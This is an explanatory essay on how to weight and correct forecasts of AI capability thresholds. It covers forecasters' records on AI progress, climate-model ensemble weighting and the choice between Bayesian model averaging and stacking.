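In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on mostly geopolitical questions). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions with known outcomes. Four were about AI: three on benchmark scores and one on whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes of these four an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

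The average log scores are about −2.6 for the superforecasters and −1.6 for the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same surprise, that language systems improved faster than people expected. A single question with the same difference in log score would favor the experts by only about 3 to 1. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, so they do not underestimate every technology.

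A simple algorithm that continued current trends did at least as well as the individual forecasters, and even the median of their forecasts did not clearly beat it. This is good evidence for extrapolation over a few years, but weaker evidence for extrapolation when changes are sudden, because many of the questions involved slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

Todd reviewed 18 months of more recent forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.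 He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 94% by September.

Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that assuming whatever they expected in six months would take six to 18 would have worked fairly well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent public predictions, of which only one came true. The misses include predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. The two findings are compatible, since pass-or-fail scoring counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, and five famous claims are a poor sample.

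Some forecasters did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, mostly early in their careers and inclined to expect fast progress. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench score (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified score | 88% | 80.9% |
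| Cybench score | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld score (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
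| OpenAI raises its autonomy risk level from low to medium | 65% | Yes |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, except the one for Cybench. The Cybench result was also well above the 55% to 66% that Pimpale and colleagues had extrapolated for January 2026. Their forecast had looked accurate until then because a single system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored within that range.

The last three rows are a rare record of forecasts about capability thresholds. Their average log score is −0.72, slightly worse than the −0.69 a forecaster would have earned by answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to show a lack of skill, but they give no sign that accuracy on benchmarks carried over to thresholds. The questions were also about what OpenAI would announce, and a developer can declare a threshold crossed as a precaution, as Anthropic did in 2025.

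AI systems now make forecasts themselves, and they are very good at ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from chance, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, typical questions earlier in the year were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a public offering by March.

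That skill did not extend to forecasting AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI forecasters may also depend on prediction market prices, and few questions about dangerous capabilities have an active market. *The copier line* finds that on ForecastBench, a test that shows AI forecasters the current market price for some questions, 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it.

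### From benchmarks to severe harm

Forecasts of rare catastrophes are almost impossible to score directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Even if the true chance were 1.5%, it would take about 245 years of observation for the expected evidence to favor that figure over 0.3% by twenty to one.

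A good record on short-term questions doesn't show which long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) suggests why skill might not transfer. Forecasters who practice on short-term questions learn that things usually change more slowly than people think, and that lesson may mislead them over longer periods.

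Forecasts of the intermediate steps toward harm are easier to check, and they have erred in both directions. Most of the 46 experts and 22 superforecasters in the biological study expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Forecasters then overestimated how much AI would help in practice. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks. The median superforecaster had expected 16% and the median virologist 40%, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The groups were small, so it is uncertain which was more accurate, but all of them overestimated the result.

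Correcting for their errors on the virology test would therefore have made the forecasters' predictions for the laboratory trial worse. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar split in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Most of the technical predictions held up, but most of those about politics and culture, including a surge in AI propaganda, did not. Severe harm usually requires both a capable system and people who succeed in using it, and a forecaster's record on benchmarks only helps us judge their predictions about the system.

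It is also hard to turn an interim result into a new estimate of risk. The condition that had raised the median expert's estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% was met in April 2025. When Parry and colleagues surveyed another panel after August, its median estimate of the chance of a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, and fell to 0.2% after the panel learned how the novices had done. The participants and the exact question had changed, so this doesn't prove anyone was inconsistent. But a planner who had raised the estimate fivefold in April would have found no support for that in the later panel's estimates.

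### Whether to shift today's forecasts

The case for correcting today's forecasts upward is that many experts, superforecasters and AI forecasters have long underestimated progress on benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. Todd also describes a mechanism behind his own mistakes, which makes such errors more likely to continue than if they were due to bad luck. Forecasters who have noticed the problem may still correct too little. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, which ended on May 11, 2026, on how long a task AI systems would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. A new Claude system had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by May 8.

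However, the five misses came from fewer than five separate surprises, which makes them weaker evidence of bias. If forecasters had no bias, five independent forecasts would all turn out too slow about 3% of the time. If the misses came from only two surprises, such as the arrival of reasoning systems and a later acceleration in research, the figure would be 25%. Some forecasts have also been too fast. By Todd's estimate, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress from the AI Futures Project. The project's staff ranked as high as 10th out of 413 in the 2025 survey, and its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says their worst benchmark forecasts were too fast.

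Forecasters have also begun to adjust. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. A planner who still moved superforecasters' dates earlier because they had once predicted the slowest progress might correct for the same error twice.

A partial correction seems reasonable, but only for the step on which forecasters have predicted progress that was too slow. Suppose the expert panel in the running example reached its probability of 0.20 by multiplying a 0.40 chance that some AI system reaches a certain benchmark score by a 0.50 chance that such a system is over the threshold. Doubling the odds of the benchmark result to correct for past underestimates raises 0.40 to 0.57 and the panel's forecast to 0.29. The average by kind of evidence then rises from 0.46 to 0.49. Doubling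 the odds of the whole forecast instead would raise it to 0.33 and push the average just above one half, the level at which the planner would act.

The laboratory trial suggests lowering the other estimate, the probability that a high-scoring system is over the threshold. Halving the odds reduces that probability from 0.50 to 0.33, and the panel's forecast becomes 0.57 × 0.33 = 0.19, close to its original value. One trial of AI systems from mid-2025 is weak evidence for a correction of that size, but unlike the long run of underestimates on benchmarks, it concerns practical help.

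## Giving every model an equal vote

A forecaster needs evidence about a source's past errors to correct its forecasts or to give it more weight than the others. Without that evidence, the forecaster can give every source the same weight. Climate scientists call this "model democracy" or "one model, one vote". According to Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, most studies still use it when they combine models from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which research centers run the same experiments on their own models. The project now offers more than 84 models from at least 43 institutions.

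There is a good case for giving every climate model an equal vote. We can't yet check which models are right about 2100, and today's climate is a poor guide. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, found that how well a model reproduces the present climate has little to do with how much change it predicts. Equal weights need no estimation, anyone can reproduce them, and nobody can adjust them to get a preferred answer. Over several generations of climate models, the plain average has also mostly matched the observed climate better than any single model.

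### What averaging guarantees

Part of this success is arithmetic, which Weigel, in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, sets out. Let m₁ to mₙ be the forecasts, M their average and x the outcome. Each error has two parts:

mᵢ − x = (mᵢ − M) + (M − x).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the n forecasts gives the mean of (mᵢ − M)², plus (M − x)², plus a cross term, 2(M − x) times the mean of (mᵢ − M). The cross term is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. Therefore

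(M − x)² = mean of (mᵢ − x)² − mean of (mᵢ − M)².

The squared error of the average forecast equals the mean squared error of the individual forecasts minus the forecasts' spread, measured as their variance. In the running example, if a system crosses the threshold (x = 1), the four forecasts of 0.80, 0.76, 0.40 and 0.20 have a mean squared error of 0.2744 and a spread of 0.0628. The difference, 0.2116, is the squared error of their average, (1 − 0.54)².

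The spread doesn't depend on the outcome, so a forecaster knows in advance that the average forecast will have a squared error 0.0628 lower than the mean squared error of the four sources. The average forecast also has a better log score than the sources' mean log score under either outcome. It scores −0.62 against their −0.76 if a system crosses the threshold, and −0.78 against their −0.94 if none does.

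But on any single forecast, at least one source always does as well as the average or better. If a system crosses the threshold, both extrapolations have squared errors below 0.06, compared with 0.21 for the average. If none does, the expert panel's error is 0.04 and the average's is 0.29. Weather forecasters can accept this because each model's strengths vary with place and season, so the average usually beats any one model over thousands of forecasts. A planner who faces a single threshold can't rely on that advantage, because there is only one outcome to forecast.

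The arithmetic also doesn't favor equal weights. The same identity holds for any weights that sum to one, as long as the mean squared error and the spread are calculated with those weights. For the average by kind of evidence, the squared error is 0.3496 − 0.0580 = 0.2916, which equals (1 − 0.46)². Disagreement isn't worth seeking for its own sake either. Adding a fifth source that gives a probability of zero would increase the spread to 0.097, but if a system crossed the threshold, the average's squared error would rise from 0.21 to 0.32.

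### Pooling overconfident forecasts

A pool of probability forecasts can consistently beat its best member. Weigel explains this using seasonal weather forecasts. Forecasters run each model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the runs often cluster too tightly around the wrong value. If the models pick up the same predictable signal but have independent errors, pooling their runs widens the range and moves its center closer to the signal. In Weigel's simulations, pooling improved forecasts only when the individual models were overconfident. Even a poor model could help if it was poor because of overconfidence and not because it missed the signal.

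Suppose two sources answer yes-or-no questions with a probability of either 0.95 or 0.05, and each favors the right answer 75% of the time. Each has an average log score of −0.79, which is worse than the −0.69 for always answering 0.50. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 37.5% of the questions, and averaging their probabilities gives 0.50 on those. Across all questions, the combined forecast has an average log score of −0.48.

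Recalibrating one source, by replacing 0.95 with 0.75 and 0.05 with 0.25, would give a score of −0.56. Pooling does better because it also uses the other source's information. But if the two sources always make the same mistakes, pooling leaves the score at −0.79, and recalibration is better. Weigel reports that real models' errors are often so similar that recalibrating a single model works at least as well as pooling several.

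### When fitted weights lose

When some sources are better than others, weights fitted to their past performance can beat equal weights, but only with enough data. Weigel compared the two approaches using about 40 years of retrospective temperature forecasts from two seasonal forecasting systems, one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and one from the UK's Met Office. The equally weighted pair did much better than either system alone, and weights fitted to all 40 years did better still. With less than 20 years of data, the fitted weights did worse than equal weights.

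Choosing the wrong weights can hurt a combined forecast more than choosing the best weights would help it. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have independent errors, with variances of 1 and 2. Equal weights give a combined variance of 0.75. The best weights, two thirds and one third, reduce it by 11% to 0.67, but giving those weights to the wrong forecasts raises it by 33% to 1.00. A forecaster would need to be more than 75% sure which source is better for these weights to beat equal weights on average. *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections* (Weigel, Knutti and colleagues, 2010) similarly finds, using a simplified model of climate change, that wrong weights can lose more information than the best weights could add, especially when natural variability is high.

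Economists had encountered the same problem and named it the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research in which plain averages repeatedly matched or beat elaborate weighting schemes that should in theory have been better. In the M4 forecasting competition, for example, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data. The usual explanation is estimation error. Weights fitted to a short record partly reflect luck, and the resulting error can outweigh the benefit of favoring better sources.

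That explanation requires the benefit of weighting to be small, and Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, find that it often is. They took forecasts of US economic growth from a survey that began in 1968 and formed all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had answered for more than 40 of the same periods. On data not used to fit the weights, the plain average was more accurate than the weighted average in about half the groups. The forecasters had similar accuracy and tended to make the same errors, so even the best weights could improve little on the plain average.

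Estimation error may not fully explain why fitted weights often fail to beat equal ones. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the usual way of producing combinations leaves statistical tests with little power to detect when fitted weights are better. If so, failing to beat the average is weak evidence that no better weights exist. There are also clear exceptions, including in forecasts of when something will happen, which is the form most forecasts about capability thresholds take. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) found that equal weights did worse than most fitted methods for such forecasts, both in simulations and on real weather data. But weather services can check these forecasts at many locations year after year, whereas the first crossing of a given AI capability threshold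 happens only once.

### What an equal vote assumes

Knutti and other researchers warned about the risks of weighting models in 2010, but Knutti later argued for abandoning strict model democracy, in which every model gets an equal vote. In *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) point out that equal voting assumes the models are reasonably independent, equally plausible and distributed around reality, and that their range represents the real uncertainty. They think none of these assumptions is strictly true.

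Climate models are not independent because research centers share ideas and often large amounts of code. The 2009 study found that, because the models share errors, averaging 22 of them left errors in present-day temperature two to three times as large as if the models had been independent. After about ten models, adding more barely helped, and about half of the typical error would have remained no matter how many similar models were added.

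The climate models are not equally plausible either. Some simulate almost no September Arctic sea ice today, while others project more in 2100 than exists now. For present-day temperature, the average of a few good models was more accurate than the average of all of them.

Shared limitations can also make every model in the ensemble err in the same direction, and no average of the models removes that error. The ensemble's range can be too wide if it includes unrealistic models (the paper's extreme example is a model of Venus) or too narrow if every model omits the same process. Nobody knows which is the case, and it may differ between questions.

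The 2017 paper therefore proposes giving less weight to models that match observations poorly or largely duplicate others. Weigel considered equal weights safer for many purposes unless there was a clear link between what scientists can observe and what they want to predict. The two positions are close, because the 2017 paper also recommends choosing weights separately for each question. They differ mostly on how often anyone can establish such a link.

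### The hot models

The sixth round of the intercomparison project severely tested equal voting because many of its models had a very high climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) reports that 18% of the models had a sensitivity above 5°C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous round. Evidence from recent warming, ancient climates and atmospheric physics suggested a lower sensitivity. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged that it was likely to be between 2.5°C and 4°C.

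In its sixth assessment, the IPCC stopped relying on the raw ensemble of climate models for its main projections of global temperature. It averaged the ranges from three studies that had weighted or adjusted the models using observed warming, then combined the result with projections from a simple model tuned to the IPCC's own estimate of climate sensitivity. Depending on the emissions scenario, this reduced projected warming in 2100 by 0.2°C to 0.7°C compared with the plain average of the models, or by 15% to 29% when warming is measured from 2015–2020.

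Plain averages had worked tolerably in earlier rounds because the models' range happened to agree with other evidence. Once it no longer did, the number of hot models reflected what research centers had submitted more than the probability of extreme warming. For researchers who needed more than global averages, the Carbon Brief article suggested a simple fix of keeping only models with a transient climate response between 1.4°C and 2.2°C. This response is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. The fix reproduced the panel's projections but discarded 40% of the ensemble.

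That fix now looks too strict. In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (2026), Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, including Knutti, find that natural fluctuations held down warming in the decades that earlier studies used to judge the models. After correcting for this and adding satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere, they estimate a transient response of 1.9°C to 2.6°C. More than half of that range lies above the 2.2°C limit.

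The new estimate is disputed. In *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, Aris (2026) quotes Gyuleva as saying the estimate needs confirmation from other sources, and reports that the climate scientist Drew Shindell is not yet convinced that the satellite trends are a good test of models. *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) finds that moderately sensitive models best match the size of the energy imbalance.

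The panel still had good reason to depart from equal votes, because it had evidence from outside the ensemble. But several studies that marked down the hot models relied on the same few decades of temperatures, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Dropping a model completely also prevents it from counting if the evidence changes. The Carbon Brief article itself recommended keeping the hot models for studying unlikely but severe outcomes, the kind that matter most to anyone planning for dangerous capabilities.

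### Published AI forecasts are not a sample

Climate scientists use the term "ensemble of opportunity" for a collection of whatever models exist. Weigel notes that its makeup depends on the number of modeling centers and their budgets and priorities. Nobody draws the models at random from all plausible ones or selects them to cover the possibilities, so the ensemble can show patterns unrelated to the climate. In the ensemble behind the panel's 2007 report, the uncertainty for 2100 looked smaller under high emissions than under lower ones only because fewer models had run the high-emissions scenario.

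Published AI forecasts are also an ensemble of opportunity. The climate studies do not discuss AI, so this is an inference from how the forecasts are produced. Researchers extrapolate benchmarks that have plenty of public scores, and people who expect fast progress may be more likely to answer a survey about it. If seven out of ten published forecasts expect a crossing before 2029, the probability of a crossing by then is not necessarily 70%. And if different people forecast 2027 and 2035, the two averages may differ partly because of who answered.

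The four assumptions behind equal voting do not hold up well here:

| Assumption | Evidence from AI forecasts |
|---|---|
| Independence | Ho and colleagues convert their ability scale into METR's time horizons, and survey participants can read both before they answer |
| Equal plausibility | In the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, the typical errors of six methods ranged from 8.2 to 19.7 percentage points |
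| Centered on reality | In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 and experts 8.6%, but it happened |
| Representative range | Extrapolations of 55% to 66% and a survey median of 62% agreed closely on Cybench, but the score was 82% |

Different weights could not have made the forecasts in the last two rows correct, because both outcomes lay outside the range of the forecasts. Forecasters can also overestimate, as they did with the number of novices who would complete the laboratory tasks. When every source errs in the same direction, forecasters need to correct the forecasts or widen the combined range.

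Unequal plausibility is easier to deal with, at least in extreme cases. An extrapolation is clearly wrong if it puts the best benchmark score at the end of 2027 below one that an AI system has already achieved, and a forecaster can remove it without fitting any weights. A climate model that shows the Arctic ice as already gone is wrong in a similar way. Katzenberger and colleagues describe a proposal to remove only severely unrealistic climate models, which avoids having to rank the rest.

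Equal voting also requires deciding what gets a vote. Climate scientists face this problem when they use several regional models driven by the same global model. If each regional projection gets one vote, the global model is counted several times. The plain average in the running example likewise counts the trend data twice. Giving each kind of evidence one vote avoids this, but it is just as much a choice of weights.

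### How many resolved questions would be enough

Elliott and Liao give a rule for when fitted weights should start to win. Let m be the number of sources, T the number of resolved questions, and g the proportion by which the expected squared error of equal weights exceeds that of the best possible weights. Under conditions that favor fitting (unbiased sources whose errors keep the same variances and correlations), fitted weights have the lower expected error only if

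g > (m − 1)/T.

The numerator is the number of weights to estimate, since the last one follows from the others. With four sources, T must exceed 3/g, which is 30 questions if equal weights are 10% worse than the best ones and 150 if they are 2% worse.

For yes-or-no questions, g is usually small because chance accounts for most of the squared error. An event with a true probability of 0.50 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error whatever the weights. Suppose three sources typically miss the true probability by 0.20 and a fourth by 0.10, all independently. Equal weights add 0.0081 to the error, and the best weights add 0.0057. The difference is 0.9% of the total expected squared error, so fitted weights need about 320 questions. The table applies the same rule to other invented cases.

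| What the sources forecast | Typical errors of the sources | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Events with a true probability of 0.50 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10 | About 320 |
| Events with a true probability of 0.20 or 0.80 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10 | About 210 |
| Events with a true probability of 0.50 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10 | About 80 |
| Events with a true probability of 0.50, two sources only | 0.20 and 0.10 | About 60 |
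| A quantity unaffected by chance | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10 | About 7 |

Benchmark scores are closest to the last row, because a score shows how far off each forecast was, not just whether something happened. But no choice of weights removes an error that all the sources share, so a shared error acts like chance. If the four sources in the last row also had a shared error of 0.20, they would need about 57 questions. The questions must also be independent, and benchmarks that rise together for the same reason are not.

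The record on thresholds is far too short for fitting weights. The 2025 survey had three questions about whether OpenAI would raise its risk levels. Four sources have three free weights, which is just enough to fit three past outcomes perfectly, including any that were due to luck. At three questions a year, collecting even the 80 in the table would take about 27 years, during which both AI systems and forecasting methods would change. Forecasters could fit weights for benchmark scores sooner, but those weights would apply only to forecasting the scores. For the step from a score to a threshold, equal votes for each kind of evidence are a reasonable starting point. Any departure from them needs a reason other than a fitted record, such as a known flaw in one source or data that two sources share.

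## Bayesian model averaging and stacking

Statisticians have two standard methods for turning a record of resolved questions into weights. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) weights each source by the probability that it is the true one. Stacking chooses the weights with which the combined forecast would have best predicted past outcomes. The two methods can produce very different weights from the same record, and both need more information than the record on capability thresholds can supply.

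### The two formulas

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, describe both methods for a list of K forecasting models, M₁ to M_K. Let y be the data so far and Δ the quantity to predict. The BMA forecast is

p(Δ | y) = Σₖ p(Δ | Mₖ, y) p(Mₖ | y).

The vertical bar means "given", and Σₖ means a sum over all K models. The term p(Δ | Mₖ, y) is model k's own forecast. Its weight, p(Mₖ | y), is its posterior probability, which is the probability that it is the true model in light of the data. Bayes' theorem gives

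p(Mₖ | y) = p(y | Mₖ) p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(y | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ).

Here p(Mₖ) is the prior probability, which the forecaster assigns before seeing the data, and p(y | Mₖ) is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the data. Most models have adjustable parameters, such as the slope of a trend. If θₖ stands for the parameters of model k, the marginal likelihood averages over their possible values:

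p(y | Mₖ) = ∫ p(y | θₖ, Mₖ) p(θₖ | Mₖ) dθₖ,

where p(θₖ | Mₖ) is the prior distribution of the parameters.

Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, point out that the log marginal likelihood is the sum of the log scores a model would have received for predicting each observation from the earlier ones. A source's BMA weight is therefore proportional to its prior probability times e raised to its total log score. In this form, BMA also works for an expert panel, which has no θ, as long as the panel stated probabilities.

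Stacking chooses the weights w₁ to w_K that maximize

(1/n) Σᵢ ln( Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) ),

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. There are n observations, yᵢ is one of them, and y₋ᵢ is all the others. The term p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) is the probability that model k gives to observation i when the analyst fits it without that observation. Holding the observation out stops a flexible model from earning weight by reproducing data it has already seen.

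Both methods use the log score. In BMA, the analyst scores each source separately and turns the totals into weights, while in stacking the analyst mixes the forecasts first and then scores the mixture.

### Could any of the sources be true?

BMA makes most sense if one of the sources could be true. Statisticians distinguish three cases, using M for the list of models. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan, 2024) explains them for social scientists.

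A problem is M-closed if one of the candidate models produced the data and the analyst doesn't know which, such as working out which of three loaded dice, each with a known bias, someone is rolling. A problem is M-complete if the analyst can conceive of the true model but cannot use it, perhaps because nobody could compute its predictions, so the candidates serve as stand-ins. A problem is M-open if the analyst knows that the true model is not among the candidates and cannot write it down. As Nold and colleagues stress, conventional BMA assumes an M-closed problem.

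AI forecasting is M-open, meaning that none of the candidate models is the true one. The true model for a capability threshold would have to include how much computing power developers will buy, which research ideas will work, how skillfully people will use the resulting systems, and how a developer will interpret a vague definition of the threshold. No extrapolation or expert panel accounts for all of these factors.

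Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, reserve the term M-open for problems in which nobody can conceive of a true model. Some thresholds may also meet this stricter definition. For example, a forecast alone can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, so a true model would have to describe the forecasts as well.

### Twenty resolved questions

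An invented example shows how much the two methods can differ in the weights they give the same sources. Two sources have forecast the same 20 yes-or-no questions. Source 1 gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 on 12 questions and 0.1 on the other 8. Source 2 gave it 0.1 on those 12 questions and 0.9 on the other 8.

If the two sources have equal prior probabilities, the odds in favor of source 1 are the ratio of the marginal likelihoods:

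(0.9¹² × 0.1⁸) / (0.9⁸ × 0.1¹²) = 9⁴ = 6,561.

BMA therefore gives source 1 a weight of 6,561/6,562, or 0.9998. The combined forecast is almost identical to source 1's, and its average log score is about (12 ln 0.9 + 8 ln 0.1)/20 = −0.98.

Stacking chooses the weight w on source 1 that maximizes the mixture's total log score. The mixture assigns the actual outcome a probability of 0.1 + 0.8w on 12 questions and 0.9 − 0.8w on 8, so the total is 12 ln(0.1 + 0.8w) + 8 ln(0.9 − 0.8w). This is highest at w = 0.625, where the mixture gives source 1's answers a probability of 0.6, the share that turned out right. The average score is then 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.67, compared with −0.69 for equal weights, which give every outcome a probability of 0.5.

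| Method | Weight of source 1 | Average log score on the 20 questions | Average score when each question is left out of the weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMA | 0.9998 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Stacking | 0.625 | −0.67 | −0.73 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The last column is included because stacking's −0.67 was calculated on the same questions used to set the weight. If the forecaster instead sets the weight using 19 questions, scores the mixture on the twentieth, and repeats this for every question, stacking's average score falls to −0.73, below that of equal weights. On new questions, a weight of 0.625 beats equal weights only if source 1 gives the better forecast more than 55% of the time. Source 1 did so on 12 of the 20 questions, which is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 81%.

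So the example is strong evidence against BMA with these two sources but gives no good reason to prefer stacking to equal weights. BMA does badly because both sources are very overconfident. If source 1's probabilities were accurate, it would have a record this bad only about once in 2,400 sets of 20 questions. The record is good evidence that neither source's probabilities are accurate, but BMA weights depend only on how the sources compare with each other.

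Stacking does better by hedging. These two sources always disagree, so the mixture equals source 1's forecast with 0.9 lowered to 0.6. Recalibrating source 1 alone would give the same numbers.

### Testing the argument for stacking

The argument for stacking over BMA assumes that no source is true. In that case, BMA eventually puts all the weight on the least wrong source as data accumulate. But a mixture of wrong sources can predict better than the least wrong one, so the forecaster should choose weights by how well the mixture predicts.

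Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the sources is true. For AI forecasts probably none is, and a false source can still predict better than a true one. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the chance of an event, x, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A source that has no information about x and always reports 0.5 is right given its information, and its expected log score is −0.69. A source that has access to x but reports its square root is wrong almost everywhere, yet its expected score is −0.58, which is better. A forecaster should therefore prefer the second source, although the first does better when x is between 0.25 and 0.67.

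The claim about where BMA ends up is a mathematical result, in which "least wrong" means having the highest expected log score. The practical concern is how quickly the weights become extreme. In the 20-question example, each question multiplies or divides the odds by nine, so luck alone can decide which source BMA favors. If the two sources were equally good, BMA would still have an 82% chance of favoring one of them by at least 81 to 1 after 20 questions.

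BMA can also put nearly all its weight on one model when the data are real. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, had a language model write 250 candidate statistical models for each of three tasks, which were to predict US counties' expected yearly losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. With data from only 20 counties per task, BMA gave the top candidate a weight of at least 0.998 on all three tasks.

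According to the 2021 paper by Yao and colleagues, stacking helps most when different models are best in different cases. When the models' forecasts are far enough apart, a model's stacking weight is roughly the share of cases that it predicts best. In the 20-question example, source 1 predicted best in 60% of cases and got a weight of 0.625. BMA also takes into account how much better the forecast was in each case. If the two sources had used probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the stacking weight would have fallen slightly, to 0.60, while the BMA odds would have risen to 96 million to 1.

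Mixing models gains little if they do not complement each other. In tests by Bhide and colleagues, stacking spread the weight over two or three candidates but predicted about as well as BMA on ten new counties per task. The total log scores were −5.999 for stacking and −5.983 for BMA on hurricanes, −370.340 for both on floods, and −177.897 for stacking and −177.922 for BMA on wildfires. The test was small, and the researchers had added a penalty that kept the stacking weights close to the BMA weights, but a more even spread of weights is still not in itself evidence of a better forecast.

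The argument also holds only if the record contains enough information to find good weights, a premise that is usually left unstated. Le and Clarke prove that, as data accumulate, stacking weights approach the ones a Bayesian decision-maker would choose to minimize expected loss. But their proof is for M-complete problems and assumes independent observations. It does not cover resolved questions about AI, which often share a cause and for which no true model is available.

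### The experiments by Yao and colleagues

The main experiments behind the preference for stacking are simulations, where researchers know the true distribution and can test each method on new data. Yao and colleagues began by drawing data from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidate models had the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8, so none was correct. BMA converged on the model with a mean of 3, while stacking mixed several. Stacking had the better average log score at all but the smallest sample sizes.

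The gain was modest because the candidate with a mean of 3 scores only 0.08 per observation below the truth, and no method could beat it by more than that. In the 20-question example, stacking and BMA differed by 0.31.

In a more realistic test, the outcome depended on 15 variables, but each of the 15 candidate models used only one. The researchers compared seven methods on samples of 5 to 200 observations, repeating the experiment 100 times. Stacking of predictive distributions did best overall, even with small samples. BMA beat every method that picked a single model, but its advantage disappeared as the sample grew and it too converged on a single model.

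They then made the problem M-closed by including the true model among the candidates, which should have suited BMA. The first candidate used one variable, the second used two, and so on up to the last, which was the true model. With large samples, nearly every method found it, but BMA did not. The researchers attribute this to the priors they had given the parameters, since BMA is optimal only on average over cases drawn from those priors.

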